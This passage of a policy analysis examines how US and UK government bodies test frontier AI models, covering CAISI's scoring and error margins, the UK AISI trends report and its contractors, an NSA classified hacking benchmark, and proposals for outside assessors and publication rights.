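CAISI was fairly open about its methods. It published the model's settings, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, and said it had committed to its set of tests before seeing results. To combine the scores, it used a statistical model in which the chance of solving a task depends on an AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty. A lead of 200 points on this scale triples the odds of success. DeepSeek's model got 800 points, give or take 28, and Opus 4.6 got 999, give or take 27. So on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time.

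These are 95% margins. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 points, give or take 46. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between its score and that of DeepSeek's model is about 54 points. The scores are 51 points apart, so CAISI could not be confident that either model was better.

CAISI gave no margins for the individual tests, though some counted more than others. Because it weighted five subjects equally and hacking had only one test, that test counted as much as all three mathematics contests together. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

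If one of the outside tests contained a mistake, its maker would have to fix the question, but CAISI would still answer for the eight-month estimate because it chose the tests and the weights. DeepSeek can ask for a correction under the Information Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to let affected people challenge what they publish. Spotting a mistake is harder, since outsiders can't rerun PortBench or the non-public ARC questions. CAISI changed its web page the day after release but did not say what it had changed.

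### AISI's trends report

Findings in the AI Security Institute (AISI) report are harder to trace to whoever produced them because the report combines two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI describes the results as "primarily" its own and names the outsiders whose public data or joint research it used. METR supplied its task-length measure, Gray Swan worked with AISI on a public contest to attack AI agents, and Artificial Analysis publishes an index that AISI used to compare open-source and closed models. The report also lists more than 60 individual contributors, but no firm that worked for AISI under contract.

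The biology and chemistry results came partly from two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. AISI calls them "privately developed" but doesn't say who developed them. DSIT had paid Gryphon, FutureHouse and Deloitte for biology or chemistry work by then, so some of the questions could be theirs. It is clearer who wrote a second group of tests, in which models write laboratory instructions. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain the method in *Long-Form Tasks*, and all three are among the report's contributors. AISI also had some of the models' instructions tried out in a laboratory that it did not name.

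A government can lawfully outsource work that affects the headline result, such as measuring the human baseline. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, and the best model did 60% better, so it scored about 61%. If AISI or its supplier had recruited stronger experts who scored 45%, the same model would have been only 35% better. A reader would want to know who chose the experts, especially since people with four years in biosecurity policy could count as equivalent to PhD holders.

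AISI says it calculated its margins of error by dividing the spread of success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. It normally ran each task ten times to get its success rate. Its self-replication tests had 11 tasks, so a typical spread of 40 percentage points gives a standard error of about 12 points. AISI's error bars show one standard error, so readers have to roughly double them to compare them with CAISI's 95% margins.

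Neither kind of margin accounts for a bad question. If a contractor wrote a wrong answer into a rubric, AISI would mark the model wrongly all ten times, and the error bar would be no wider.

AISI left out the names of the models and the details of its most dangerous tasks. Withholding the task details is sensible, but without the model names, nobody outside AISI can compare its score for a model with someone else's, which makes mistakes harder to find. AISI would have to find and correct most errors itself. It would also depend on corrections from METR and Artificial Analysis for the estimate that open-source models are four to eight months behind closed ones. The UK government planned to use the report to inform policy, so an uncorrected mistake could affect policy.

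### A classified test with one judge

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA now decides out of public view which AI models the government wants to see early. It uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability that the order created. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop the benchmark together. According to IAPS, a think tank, they consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through NIST, about the threshold. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting others, which models are "covered frontier models".

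The director therefore helps set the standard and has the final say on who meets it. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The review is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. The order set a 60-day deadline for defining which models it covers. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), the administration announced on 3 August that the tests were final but did not immediately explain the metrics or how it would report results.

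This arrangement satisfies the rule on inherently governmental functions because a senior official makes the decision. But that rule only limits how much officials may delegate, and does not require anyone to check the officials themselves. The people most likely to notice a faulty task in the benchmark would be those who had approved it. The NSA may also benefit from a low threshold, which would give it early access to more models.

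### Adding an outside assessor

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run for federal agencies, as third-party assessors. The proposal argues that nobody outside the framework has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It names four candidates: a security center run by the nonprofit MITRE, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have done AI and cybersecurity work and already have relationships with the agencies involved.

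The federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) would carry out the assessments, but the agencies would still make the decisions. This arrangement is modeled on FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service and officials authorize it. An important difference is that cloud companies usually pay their own assessors, while the Defense Department would fund the centers.

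According to the proposal, an extra assessor would add time and expense, but both would be manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. It doesn't estimate the added time in days. A ten-day assessment would either take up a third of the government's 30 days of early access or delay the developer. The centers could avoid much of this delay by checking the benchmark and the threshold before a model arrives, and reviewing individual decisions only when a score is close to the threshold.

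A more serious objection is that these centers depend on the agencies they would check. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* notes that the centers must have a long-term strategic relationship with their sponsoring agency. That relationship is meant to help them give independent advice. It protects them from developers' money, but it protects them less from the sponsor, which decides whether to renew the agreement. The problem is clearest for the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing center, because its sponsor is the NSA.

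A center sponsored by another agency would be a better choice. The assessor could also have the right to report disagreements directly to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material. The NSA's director could still overrule the assessor, but Congress would know.

### The halt to public reports

In the same month as the order, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department had already removed a web page about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

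Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary why officials had blocked reports, removed the agreements and forced out two directors, one of whom, Collin Burns, had lasted four days. Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had directed it in the AI plan to study the subject and publish as appropriate. He asked for answers by 1 September, but it is unclear whether he got them.

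The halt was only partial, though ABC News reported in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of releases includes three assessments of Chinese models after the June order, along with new draft guidance. One assessment, of GLM-5.2, came out on 17 July. Another, conducted jointly with AISI, found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than NIST's previous leader among open-weight models.

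The public lacks reports on American models. The last one devoted to an American developer's model seems to date from joint tests with AISI in late 2024, so the center was publishing few such reports even before the halt. The halt made the center less likely to resume publishing them.

### Staff who report to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, reports that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the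 center.

By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that politics will influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. Supporters say a center closer to the president could become more prominent and perhaps get more money.

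The supporters have a point, because the center's findings have had little influence from inside the Commerce Department. But the White House can consider the findings without supervising the testers. An informal arrangement is also worse for accountability than an open transfer, since nobody outside can tell who approved a report or asked for a change. The center has no permanent director to resist such a request, and its acting director also runs NIST.

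Outsiders have found it hard to get documents about the White House's unpublished testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies for them, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes the group's fear that secrecy could hide corruption. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

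### The right to publish

An outside evaluator offers only limited protection against political pressure if the contract gives the government sole control over publication. A minister or a White House adviser can't order the evaluator's staff to change a score, but officials can withhold the report.

Scale AI's chemistry benchmark suggests the value of being able to publish. Scale published the results itself, at a time when CAISI was publishing nothing comparable on American models. SecureBio and Analygence had paid orders, but no published result can be traced to either. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the administration may have had no objection to Scale's findings, and the paid orders were probably more for test questions than for reports.

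METR's and SecureBio's reports on GPT-5.6 did not need the White House's permission, though METR's needed OpenAI's. An evaluator that works for a government on an unreleased model may need permission from both the government and the developer, and either could block its report.

A contract clause that keeps the test questions secret is worth having, but one that also covers the supplier's conclusions lets officials suppress bad news. A better contract would let the supplier publish a summary of its findings if the government had not done so within, say, 60 days. Officials could remove dangerous details and the developer's trade secrets but would have to give written reasons, and the supplier could say if it disagreed with a cut.

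A supplier that hopes for another contract may never use this right to publish. It would be more likely to do so if publication were the normal procedure, with a date fixed before anyone knew the result. Joint testing with another government can also help. AISI was a partner in the Kimi K3 assessment, so it had its own copy of the findings and its own website to publish them on.

None of this works for classified results such as the NSA's. An evaluator can take concerns about those results only to people with clearance, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees. Doing so can correct an error inside government, but the public may never learn of it.

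### Scrutiny in Britain

AISI has no more legal protection from its ministers than CAISI has. It is part of DSIT, so a minister could tell it to stop publishing. Its record of openness depends on policy and habit. Outsiders can check its work in three main ways, each suited to a different kind of question.

Parliament is best at finding out who is responsible. Ministers have to answer questions about AISI, and a select committee can call for witnesses and papers, including from a contractor. But civil servants normally give evidence on the minister's behalf, so an AISI scientist who disagreed with a decision could not easily say so. A committee could ask who wrote AISI's biology questions and whether anyone else had checked them, but its members would struggle to judge the answer without expert help. The government usually replies to a committee's report within two months.

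The National Audit Office can look more deeply into the contracts because it has a legal right to see government documents and can examine records that contractors hold. It could compare what DSIT paid Deloitte for with what AISI received, and report on the quality without publishing any test questions. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can then question the department's top civil servant, who is personally responsible for the spending. The auditors are not allowed to question the merits of a policy, and a full study can take many months, by which time AISI may have replaced the test.

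Anyone can request information from DSIT under the Freedom of Information Act, including information that a contractor holds on the department's behalf. DSIT normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse if finding the material would cost more than £600, or if an exemption applies, such as national security, commercial interests or information given in confidence. Material from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, is exempt altogether. A requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner, which is easier than the lawsuit that Protect Democracy had to bring.

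A narrow request would probably work best. DSIT could hardly claim that a supplier's name was secret after publishing the supplier's contract, and the number of experts behind a baseline would not help anyone make a weapon. The questions and rubrics would almost certainly stay private, so someone at AISI or its supplier would still have to find any wrong answers in a rubric.
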